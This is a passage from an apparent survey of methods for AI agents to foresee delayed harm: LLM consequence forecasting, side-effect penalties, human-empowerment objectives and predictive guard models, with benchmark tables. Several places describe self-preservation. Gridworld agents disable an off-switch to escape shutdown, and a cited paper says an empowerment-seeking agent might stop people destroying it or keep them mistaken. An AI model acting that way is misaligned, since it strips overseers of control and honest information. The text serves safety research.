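| Vicuna 13B | Best of several answers | 95 / 2 | 77 / 13 | 52 / 31 |
| Vicuna 13B | Debate | 92 / 2 | 76 / 14 | 54 / 25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Step-by-step reasoning | 99 / 1 | 71 / 23 | 55 / 41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Best of several answers | 99 / 0 | 62 / 18 | 52 / 39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Debate | 99 / 0 | 61 / 18 | 50 / 39 |

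The system's most impressive results, on AdvBench, are the weakest evidence of foresight, because AdvBench consists of plainly harmful instructions that a model can refuse without predicting events years ahead. On WildGuardMix, where some prompts hide a harmful request inside a long story, the system won only 50% to 61% of comparisons. Sun and colleagues think the stories interfere with its predictions. This weakness is worrying because the method is meant to find harms that aren't obvious.

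An AI judge may also prefer an answer because it discusses consequences at length, even if they are unrealistic. Sun and colleagues reduced one known bias by swapping the order of the answers, but no human judges checked GPT-4o's preferences in the benchmark comparisons.

The models are also old. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the version of Vicuna was an "uncensored" one with little safety training. GPT-4o-mini made the predictions in both halves of the table, so Vicuna was using predictions from a stronger model. On SafeRLHF, the win rates were 12 to 15 points lower for GPT-4o-mini, which used its own predictions, than for Vicuna. Sun and colleagues suggest that a better-trained model may have already learned enough about consequences that the extra simulation helps less. If so, the gains for current models could be much smaller, though there was no such decline on AdvBench and two models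 are too few to establish a trend.

Sun and colleagues used a real case, Dieselgate, the scandal over Volkswagen software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. They wrote a prompt in which an engineering manager asks for help with such software. The first answer explained how to build it. The system then predicted an investigation and a public outcry, and the revised answer strongly advised against building it.

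The test left out names and dates so that the model couldn't recall what happened, but that probably wasn't enough. News organizations around the world covered the scandal after it broke in 2015, and few other stories involve cars that detect emissions tests, so a model could recognize the case from the software alone. The manager also more or less described a fraud, which made the harm easy to see. A fairer test would use a decision whose consequences became public only after the model's training ended.

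Good predictions didn't always lead to good advice. In one example, a user planning a robbery asked how long to keep the getaway driver waiting. The system correctly predicted the harm to the neighbourhood and others, but its revised answer gave that harm too little weight and still recommended keeping the wait as short as possible.

When Sun and colleagues sorted the errors they saw in the predicted events, 71.6% were causal inconsistencies, 16.2% were logical inconsistencies and only 1.4% were factual. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often the system was wrong. They do suggest that the model struggled more with cause and effect than with facts, and the whole method depends on predicting cause and effect.

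### Simulated brainstorming about new products

In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had language models run the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method that people normally use with pen and paper. Participants write a subject in the middle of the page and ask what would happen if it came about. They then ask the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds.

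The researchers tried it on four AI products at different stages of development: a companion chatbot, a talking toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a concept for an app that would match people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. For each product, six copies of GPT-4.1 mini worked separately, each with a one-word attitude to AI such as "alarmed", "curious" or "enthusiastic". In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90% of the third-round consequences were risks rather than benefits.

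Over 30 runs per product, the six agents produced an average of 86 consequences for the toy and up to 110 for the griefbot. After the researchers' software removed benefits and duplicates, 27 to 47 distinct risks remained. Many were large in scale, such as the griefbot causing the collapse of the legal and moral frameworks that govern personal identity.

Of the 290 experts who rated risks, 170 rated those found by the agents and 120 rated those found by people. Neither group knew the source. The experts called 93% of the agents' risks systemic, meaning that they could affect society widely, while seven senior specialists (the study's "domain leaders") put the share at about 75%. People working without AI found fewer and mostly narrower risks, which the experts considered more likely but less novel. The comparison isn't quite even, because different experts rated the two sets and the agents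 were told to look for systemic consequences.

The leaders found the agents' lists broad, and one said that a few of the risks were new to them. The leaders still added 19 risks of their own. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy about being abused, and whether the school or the police would hear of it. Another risk was that a griefbot might take over funeral arrangements that families and religious communities have always handled. These situations are concrete, whereas the agents tended to write about "regulatory fragmentation" and "market volatility".

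### Outcomes the model cannot express

The collision simulator shows the difference between an outcome that is improbable in a model and one the model can't produce. The search found improbable cases, such as one aircraft turning unusually fast while another descended steeply. But the simulated sensors had no errors and the simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so no search of this simulator could find a collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the instruction. For these outcomes, $p$ is 0 in the formula at the start of this section, so the chance of seeing one is 0 for any number of rollouts.

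Robust decision making has the same limit. It searches for futures in which a plan fails, but it varies only the factors that analysts have listed. To find failures that the model leaves out, someone has to change the model. If designers added noisy sensors and disobedient pilots to the simulator, collisions that it could not produce before would become possible, though improbable, and adaptive stress testing could search for them.

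Language models blur this distinction because they can describe almost any harm, so a harm missing from their output may still be one they could describe if asked. Fröhling and colleagues compared Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 on the first step of their method and found almost no environmental effects in the output of any of them. GPT-5 could easily explain electronic waste, but unlike the leaders, the agents didn't raise it for the toy.

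More runs of the same kind wouldn't have filled this gap, because the mix of topics hardly changed from run to run and the number of distinct risks levelled off after about 20 runs. Different models also shared the gap, as models in an ensemble can. Asking about each category of harm by name, as Fröhling and colleagues suggest, would probably help, but only with categories that somebody has listed.

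Asking who is affected may be a better way to find a missing variable. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026), a language model plays a few people with a stake in an AI product, such as a developer, a user and a regulator. Each names other people who are affected by the product or influence it. Those people then do the same, until nobody new comes up or the process reaches a limit. A server agent could start with the other teams, learn of the security staff from them, and learn of the auditor from the security staff. It would then have the missing variable even though nobody had planned for it.

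Zhou and colleagues connected these simulated people in a network, had them pass risks to one another, and compared the results with simpler methods. The simulated people who linked otherwise separate groups suggested the most novel risks. The parent, for example, warned that a child might rely so heavily on a companion chatbot that they don't develop a normal social life. Raters gave this risk the top score for novelty, although earlier research had described it.

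Zhou and colleagues compared the simulated risks with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops. All the simulated methods together matched only 108 of these (44%). The quality scores were then based on these matches, so a simulated risk that no practitioner had thought of didn't count. The scores therefore can't measure how well the method finds risks that people overlook.

A separate experiment with 11 teams of young chatbot users gives better evidence that the lists are useful. Teams that started from the network's risks went on to find more risks, including more systemic ones, than teams that started from the practitioners' risks.

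Language models seem most useful for finding harms that somebody has written about but that an agent's designers forgot. The auditor is a good example, and there are probably many others. Fröhling and colleagues doubt that the method finds true "unknown unknowns", because language models learn from past text and tend to rearrange what people have already anticipated.

Broad knowledge also doesn't include local facts. Suppose a court has ordered the company to keep a particular log file, and the order exists only in a lawyer's inbox. A language model's training data may include similar cases, and the model may suggest checking for such an order, but it has no information about this one until someone checks.

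### False alarms

A model that can describe almost any harm will also describe many that never happen. The domain leaders rejected some of the agents' predicted risks as too vague, such as "changes in family values", and others as too generic, such as data breaches, which could happen with any AI product. One leader doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion. Researchers can't calculate a false-alarm rate from these judgements. They would have to follow the products for years and see which harms occurred.

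The ratings don't narrow the lists down much. Experts rated the likelihood of the agents' risks on a five-point scale, and the averages for the four products ranged only from 3.57 to 3.84, even though one product was already widely used and another was only a concept. If every product has dozens of serious and fairly likely risks, the list is a good starting point for discussion, but an agent can't use it to decide when to stop.

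Long chains of events make alarms look more credible than they are. In Sun and colleagues' system, an event's likelihood is conditional on everything before it in the chain having happened. Suppose that "medium" means 50%. A chain of four medium events then has only a 6% chance of happening in full, but the system still treats the last event as "medium" when ranking it.

Numerical estimates would help if they were accurate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes some recent work as promising. In that work, language models played experts and gave risk estimates that correlated closely with those of human experts. Correlation is enough for ranking risks but not for deciding whether to act, because the estimates of a model that overestimated every risk tenfold would still correlate perfectly with the true probabilities.

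Adaptive stress testing can produce false alarms by exploiting simulator mistakes that make the world look too dangerous, much as a planner exploits mistakes that make a plan look too good. Some of the near-collisions happened because one aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another. Lee and colleagues point out that real pilots get an early warning of nearby traffic, which the simulator didn't model, so these cases are even rarer in reality than in the simulator. The developers could have tuned ACAS X to step in sooner, but pilots would then have received more unnecessary alerts.

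ACAS X shows that a better system can reduce both problems at once. In one large set of simulated encounters, it gave 52% fewer alerts than TCAS and lowered the risk of near-collisions. But its developers had a statistical model of air traffic built from a large amount of radar data, and nobody has comparable records of what happens after an agent deletes a file.

Without such data, even a fairly accurate forecaster can give mostly false alarms. Suppose the server agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of which would cause serious delayed harm, and its forecaster flags nine of those ten. The forecaster checks 50 possible consequences of every action and has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each one. About 5% of the harmless actions will then set off an alarm, giving roughly 490 false alarms and nine real ones.

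Fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. If the agent responds to each alarm by compressing files instead of deleting them, it loses 2 points per alarm and saves 100 when the alarm is real. On average, this is slightly worse than ignoring every alarm. Halving the false alarms would make compressing worthwhile. But if each alarm instead stopped the agent until a person replied, the delay could easily lose more than 2 points, and someone who gets over 50 false alarms for every real one may well stop reading them.

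## Deciding which consequences count

Even with a forecaster that never raised a false alarm, the server agent would still have to choose what to do. Suppose it knew for certain that deleting the logs would free up disk space for a month, get the company fined and leave another team unable to explain a customer's missing payment. Disk space, money and a customer's trust have no common unit. The benefits and harms also fall on different people, since the agent's own team gets the space while the customer bears part of the loss. Averaging and minimax regret can't settle the choice, because both require a value for each outcome.

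The options also differ in what the agent can undo. If it compresses the logs today, it can still delete them next month, but it can't recover logs it has deleted. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, explain that designers may score a task wrongly and correct the scoring later, but the correction doesn't help if the agent has already destroyed something it can't replace.

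### Three ways to combine objectives

The simplest method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each outcome by a weight and adds up the results. Large enough gains can then offset any loss. If deletion gave 60 other teams 2 points each, their 120 points would outweigh the 100-point loss from the audit, even if one person bore the whole loss.

A weighted sum can also rule out compromises. Suppose deleting logs scores 10 for disk space and 0 for record keeping, leaving them alone scores 0 and 10, and compressing them scores 4 on both. However the designers split the weight between the two objectives, either deleting the logs or leaving them alone gets at least 5 and compressing them gets 4, so the agent never compresses them.

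Hard limits forbid certain outcomes regardless of the benefits. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that must never make its starting state unreachable. The agent can't make an omelette because it would have to break eggs. A test based only on whether an action is reversible also treats breaking one vase as just as bad as breaking a hundred. Hard limits can even rule out every action available to an agent. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) warn that a rule against ever decreasing human power might do this.

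The agent could instead keep the objectives separate, discard any option that another one beats on every objective, and let a person choose from the rest. This avoids setting weights, but it may not narrow the choice much. If ten options have random, independent scores on two objectives, about three remain on average. With five objectives, about eight remain, and a person would have to choose among them every time the agent reached such a decision.

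### Penalising lost options

All three methods need a list of objectives, and the missing auditor shows how easily designers can leave something out. Side-effect penalties try to avoid listing every harm. They rely on the idea that a harmful change usually takes away something that somebody could have done later. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives its task reward minus

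$$\beta \, d(s; s')$$

Here $s$ is the actual situation and $s'$ is a baseline, such as the situation if the agent had done nothing. The function $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

*Relative reachability* measures the distance by what the agent can no longer reach. Let $R(x;y)$ be 1 if the agent is already in situation $y$, smaller the more steps it needs to get there from $x$, and 0 if it can never get there. Averaged over all situations $z$ in the set $S$, the loss is

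$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z \in S} \max\left(R(s';z) - R(s;z),\, 0\right)$$

Breaking a hundred vases puts more situations out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. The exact calculation is feasible only in tiny worlds because it compares every pair of situations, and a million situations make a trillion pairs.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reach a similar penalty from another direction. They assume that the agent may get a second, unknown task in the same place after it finishes the first. On finishing in situation $s$, it receives a bonus of

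$$\beta \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$ and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps that task would take. An agent that breaks a vase loses the part of the bonus that comes from tasks involving the vase.

The bonus gives the agent a reason to take away food that a person is about to eat, because some future task might need it. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues simulate a second agent that did nothing during the first task. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have completed it, so the larger of their two step counts replaces $N_i(s)$. The agent then earns nothing for tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

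In the paper's small grid-based test worlds, the exact version of this method caused no side effects and didn't interfere with the food. A neural-network approximation, which could handle a slightly larger puzzle, averaged between 0.12 and 1.04 side effects per episode, while an agent without the bonus caused between one and three.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli use a set of other goals in place of reachable situations. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing. With $n$ other goals, the agent's adjusted reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ is

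$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

$R(s,a)$ is the task reward and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value the agent could attain on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ and then did its best on that goal. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses this averaged form. The 2019 paper divides the total change by a scaling factor instead.

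Suppose the designers give the server agent three other goals, with these invented values:

| Other goal | Doing nothing | Deleting | Compressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out who logged in last year | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Trace an old fault | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Install a large database | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Mean absolute change | 0 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

Deletion is now worth $10 - 0.63\lambda$ and compression $8 - 0.05\lambda$, so the agent chooses compression once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.4. When $\lambda$ exceeds 160, the penalty for compressing is larger than the 8 points it earns, so the agent does nothing.

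None of the three goals involves an auditor. The agent also doesn't need to simulate as far as step 200, because the loss of options counts as soon as it deletes the logs. The penalty can therefore prevent a harm that every model in an ensemble omits, as long as the world model includes the logs and some other goal depends on them.

### The early experiments

The 2019 experiments took place in five gridworlds, simple simulated rooms made of squares. Each room could lead the agent into a different mistake: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The planning agents had perfect world models and looked nine steps ahead.

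| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Full method | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Without planning | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Compared with the starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Compared with never having acted | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
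| Penalising losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, 2018 version | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

The agents had 30 randomly generated goals, but five were enough in a separate test. Turner and colleagues took this as a sign that the ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to pursue others.

The gridworlds had only dozens of possible situations. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and an agent can disturb a pattern just by walking past it. The paper noted that penalties of this kind needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments.

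Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks with a single other goal. To generate that goal, they trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw during random exploration into one number. The penalized agent caused 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% as many side effects as an agent trained with the same learning algorithm but no penalty. The penalized agent earned more task reward on two of the tasks, about the same on one and less on the other.

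These results were promising for 2020 but had weaknesses. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels the agents had trained on. A cruder penalty for any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects on two tasks, but the agent trained with it earned less reward, and usually none on the task where new cells kept appearing at random. The agent with attainable utility preservation stopped moving when λ was too high.

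### What recent work has added

Learning a value function for every other goal is hard for a language-model agent. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use scores from other models instead. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious fallback, and the differences add up to the penalty. The system also adjusts λ as it runs:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

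Here $\ell_t$ is the harm at step $t$, $\alpha$ is the harm rate the designers will accept, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. If $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are both 0.1, a harm of size 1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so $\lambda$ has no net change over ten steps if one of them causes a harm of that size.

One test of this used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played *Hero of Kendrickstone* while five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for qualities such as honesty and harm.

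| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the least harmful option | 0% | 35.0 |

At the 15% target, the agent avoided about two-fifths of the violations without losing any reward. Stricter targets reduced the reward. The averages come from only ten runs of 100 steps each. A separate call to Sonnet classified what counted as a violation, so the rates are only as reliable as those classifications.

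Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate doesn't suit extremely rare catastrophes. It isn't ideal for delayed harm either, because λ rises only after someone reports a harm. If the server agent deleted a log at every step and each audit came 200 steps later, it could delete 200 logs before the first correction. Overman and Bayati's guarantee allows for delays, but only by tolerating more harm early on.

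Another line of work measures what people can still do, where attainable utility preservation measures what the agent can still do. It builds on *empowerment*, originally a measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over later situations. Heitzig and Potham define a person's power, in bits, as

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^2$$

where $C_g$ is the chance that the person attains goal $g$, discounted for delay. Someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power. If each attempt had only a 50% chance, they would have 0 bits, because squaring the chances favours reliable options. The sum covers a wide range of goals that people might have, so the agent doesn't need to know what anyone actually wants.

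They combine people in a way that limits trade-offs:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

$I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and a larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. With ξ = 3, reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain to seven others who started with 1 bit each, though a large enough gain to eight others could outweigh that loss. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain to a single other person would outweigh it.

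This objective gives the agent a reason to ask before doing something irreversible, since the person keeps the power to choose until the agent acts. In one toy model, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99. With these values, the agent asks for confirmation once and then obeys. Asking many more times would leave the person less able to get anything done, because they might also make a mistake when confirming.

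Heitzig and Potham also list some less welcome behaviours. The agent might prevent people from destroying it, or keep them mistaken about what others will do if the mistake helps them reach their goals. Their evidence consists of informal predictions and proofs about toy models. A predecessor, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), gives algorithms for calculating such measures, but they must be given a world model. Djaffal and colleagues point out that this model must already contain the people affected. A human-power objective can't protect an auditor who is missing from the model, whereas the three-goal penalty above needed only the logs.

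Language models can already be trained on a simpler version of the empowerment objective. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) reports that coding assistants trained this way helped simulated programmers solve more problems on the first attempt than any comparison method did. However, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how an assistant that increases its user's empowerment can reduce a bystander's. A server agent would do this if it freed space for its own team at the expense of the people who investigate fraud.

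### Objections to the penalties

Every penalty depends on its baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it would not have caused. In a simulated sushi restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues built in 2018, agents with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

Comparing outcomes with a world in which the agent never acted solves that problem but creates another, called offsetting. For example, an agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt may then put the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have if the agent had never acted. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. Each action then counts only once, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it later.

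But comparing with doing nothing from the current step onward can leave an agent with no reason to prevent delayed harm, as Krakovna and colleagues show in their 2020 paper. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. When the agent opens the door, a simulation of doing nothing afterward shows the vase breaking, so the agent is penalized. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so it has no reason to close the door. They recommend comparing with never having acted after all, although their experiments didn't include the conveyor-belt test for offsetting.

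Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both bring the world closer to how it would have been without the agent. Closing the door is considerate, but putting the vase back defeats the purpose of the task, and no baseline alone can distinguish the two. Doing nothing may also be unsafe. In the 2018 paper's example of a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in a car that would have crashed anyway.

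People also object that the absolute value in the formula penalises improvements. If the server agent repaired a broken backup system, many other goals would become easier and its penalty would rise. The reply is that penalising improvements also discourages the agent from escaping shutdown. An agent that is about to be shut down can't pursue any goal, so escaping counts as an improvement on all of them, and the version that penalised only losses did disable the off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues got the same result with their losses-only penalties when they compared outcomes with those of never having acted, but they accept that penalising gains can obstruct desirable changes. Designers can reward a particular improvement enough to outweigh the penalty, but only if they anticipate it.

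Someone also has to choose the goals and weights. Random goals worked in the gridworlds, where almost any goal involved the few objects in the room. On a real server, most random arrangements of files don't matter to anyone, so designers would probably have to pick the goals or learn them from people. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Heitzig and Potham derive much of their objective from stated principles, but still leave six parameters to set, including how strongly to protect people with little power.

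The method can fail if the goals are poorly chosen. If all three of the server agent's other goals needed only free space, as installing the database does, the mean change would be 0.1 for deletion and 0.05 for compression. The agent would then delete the logs unless λ exceeded 40.

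## Separate forecasters that can stop an agent

Side-effect penalties change how an agent scores its own options, so only someone who can change that scoring can use them. A guard is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out, and can block the action or send it back for revision.

A *reactive guard* checks the agent's past actions and the one it is about to take, using only what is already visible. It can stop an agent from emailing a password file to a stranger, because that looks wrong immediately. A *predictive guard* also forecasts where the actions are leading and checks the forecast.

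*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a driver update. An agent has set up a tool that calculates a video game's lighting in advance and relies on version R580 of the graphics driver. The agent later plans to install version R590 to train a machine-learning model on the same computer. The new driver lacks a component that the lighting tool needs, so the update would break the earlier work. A reactive guard would probably still allow it, since driver updates are routine. To catch the problem, a guard has to connect the update to something the agent did much earlier and predict the result.

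*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example even closer to the shared server, in which an agent clears out logs and auditors later can't trace what happened.

### Estimating risk from past runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, forecast with simple statistics. Experts first choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. Every situation then becomes a short list of yeses and noes. The guard counts how often past runs moved from each list to each other list, and turns the counts into probabilities:

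$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from situation $i$ to situation $j$, $n_i$ is the total number of recorded moves from $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of situations that could come next. Adding 1 to each count stops the guard from treating a possible event as impossible just because it isn't in the records. For example, if two situations could follow "logs deleted" and none of the server's 20 recorded moves from it led to an audit, an audit still gets a probability of 1/22. This only works if the experts made "audit" one of the facts.

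The guard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe situation, and it intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold. Suppose agents on the server delete the logs in 30% of runs, and someone later needs the deleted logs in 20% of those cases. The chance of staying safe is 94% before the deletion and 80% after it. With a threshold of 90%, the guard intervenes only after the agent has deleted the logs. To get the warning in time, the designers would have to include the agent's planned action in the description of the situation.

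Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the guard on Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. The guard warned of every violation in advance. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on separate safe drives. Its average warning time at that threshold ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the seven scenarios, and was under a second in three of them. The longest warning time in the paper, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, which also set off an alarm in every safe scenario.

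The guard was also tested on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. It either stopped the robot for good or warned it and let it reconsider.

| Guard's response | Intervenes if the chance of staying safe is below | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
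| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest guard prevented 94% of the unsafe behaviour, but the robot completed 82% fewer tasks. Warnings gave a much better trade-off. With them, the robot completed about as many tasks as it did under the most lenient stopping rule, but with half as much unsafe behaviour.

The method can have a mathematical guarantee that its estimates are close to the true probabilities, but only with enough data. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per scenario, but they calculate that even the weaker of two possible guarantees would need between 185 and 1,016. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts contain everything relevant about the past.

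### Asking a language model what could go wrong

SafePred uses a language model to predict the effects of each action before the agent takes it, and doesn't need a list of facts or a record of past runs. The model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan and recent steps, and a set of written safety rules. It predicts how the screen will change and describes longer-term effects, such as damage that can't be undone. It also names any rules the predicted outcome would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent gets an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

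Chen and colleagues make the long-term forecast in a single prediction rather than simulating each step, because they consider long rollouts unreliable on changing screens. Their view fits the evidence on compounding errors.

On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which a GPT-4o agent followed the safety rules from 87% to 99%, and the share it completed from 22% to 35%. With HarmonyGuard, a reactive guard, the shares were 93% and 24%.

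The evidence on delayed harm is much weaker. Chen and colleagues classified 44 of the 100 tasks as involving long-term risk, such as storing a password in plain text. Without a guard, the agent already followed the rules in 41 of them (93.2%), so SafePred's perfect score is an improvement of three tasks. A general safety instruction in the agent's prompt also led to a perfect score, but the agent then completed only one task.

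The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on the 44 long-term tasks as 35%, but this seems to be a mistake. It is the same as the rate for all 100 tasks, and 35% of 44 isn't a whole number. With SafePred, the agent completed 35 tasks overall and 24 of the 56 short-term ones, which leaves 11 long-term tasks, or 25%. Without a guard, it completed ten long-term tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms, which makes it hard to test SafePred on what it was designed for.

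### Training one model to forecast and then judge

SafePred relies on a language model's existing knowledge of consequences, whereas JANUS trains the guard to forecast them. To create the training data, Xiong and colleagues used language models to generate tasks and simulate both the agent's steps and the computer's replies, so that dangerous actions never touched a real system. They cut each run at important decisions. GPT-5.5 labelled the part before each cut as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarised what happened afterwards. This produced 75,180 training examples.

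The guard started as Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and learned two tasks:

1. Read the part before the cut and write a few sentences about what the agent will do next and what will result.
2. Read the same part together with that forecast, and choose one of the three labels.

For each example, the model wrote eight forecasts and made eight judgments based on each. A judgment earned reward mostly for having the right label. A forecast earned

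$$0.5 \times \text{similarity to what really happened} + 0.5 \times \text{average reward of its judgments}$$

The second half rewards forecasts that mention what matters for safety, because a forecast could be accurate about ten harmless steps and leave out the one that breaks something.

In use, the guard makes a new forecast at every step and blocks the agent only if the label is "unsafe". Xiong and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks with an agent running on Qwen3-32B. Their main measure, the attack success rate, is the share of test runs that end in harm, although some tasks involve no attacker. The rate averaged 0.071 with JANUS, 0.230 across six other guards and 0.397 with no guard.

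Almost two-thirds of the lead over the other guards comes from one benchmark, LPS-Bench, which tests whether computer-using agents notice delayed risks while planning long tasks. The results there also show how much the forecasts contribute:

| Guard on LPS-Bench | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.842 |
| Best of the other guards | 0.323 |
| JANUS, never trained to forecast | 0.211 |
| JANUS, trained to forecast but judging without one | 0.163 |
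| JANUS | 0.075 |
| JANUS, given the true future | 0.053 |

The best of the other guards was Qwen3-8B before this training. Training it to judge without forecasting lowered attack success from 0.323 to 0.211, and adding forecasting lowered it to 0.075. Forecasting therefore accounts for about 55% of JANUS's improvement over that guard, but only 18% of its improvement over having no guard, because even an ordinary guard prevents most of the harm on this benchmark.

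On two other benchmarks, JANUS led only when it used forecasting. Without forecasting, it did worse than the best rival on AgentDojo (0.092 against 0.062, where lower is better) and AgentLAB (0.143 against 0.123). The full version beat the best rival on each, scoring 0.054 on AgentDojo and 0.088 on AgentLAB. This is the best evidence so far that forecasts can make a guard more effective.

This result comes from a single training run of each version, and small changes in training made a big difference. When Xiong and colleagues trained forecasting and judging separately, attack success on LPS-Bench was 0.484, far worse than with no forecasting. They also tried five weightings of the two halves of the forecast reward on the benchmarks used for the main results. Reporting the best-balanced one may make JANUS look somewhat better than it would on new tasks.

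JANUS was also less effective with less of the run to work from. On LPS-Bench, attack success was 0.498 when JANUS was given only the first quarter of each run, 0.279 with half and 0.151 with three-quarters. Much of its effectiveness therefore depends on evidence that appears fairly late, which is a problem if the agent does harm near the start, such as deleting the logs.

AgentDojo is the only benchmark on which Xiong and colleagues measured how many harmless tasks the agent completed. The agent completed 68% of 97 tasks, with or without a guard. They don't report a completion rate for LPS-Bench, so some of the improvement there could come from blocking useful work.

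### When a forecast doesn't make the agent safer

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens between the forecast and the agent's next action. They compared an agent with no forecaster, one that could choose to consult a forecaster, and one whose actions had to pass a forecaster that could block them. The forecaster followed SafePred's design and by default ran on the same model as the agent.

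They used two benchmarks. HarnessAudit consists of office-style computer work with rules about who may access what, and it scores adherence to those rules and task completion from 0 to 100. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks, and the last columns of the table give the percentage that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Agent | Office rules: no forecaster | Optional | Blocking | Office completion: no forecaster | Blocking | Household safe success: no forecaster | Blocking |
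|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

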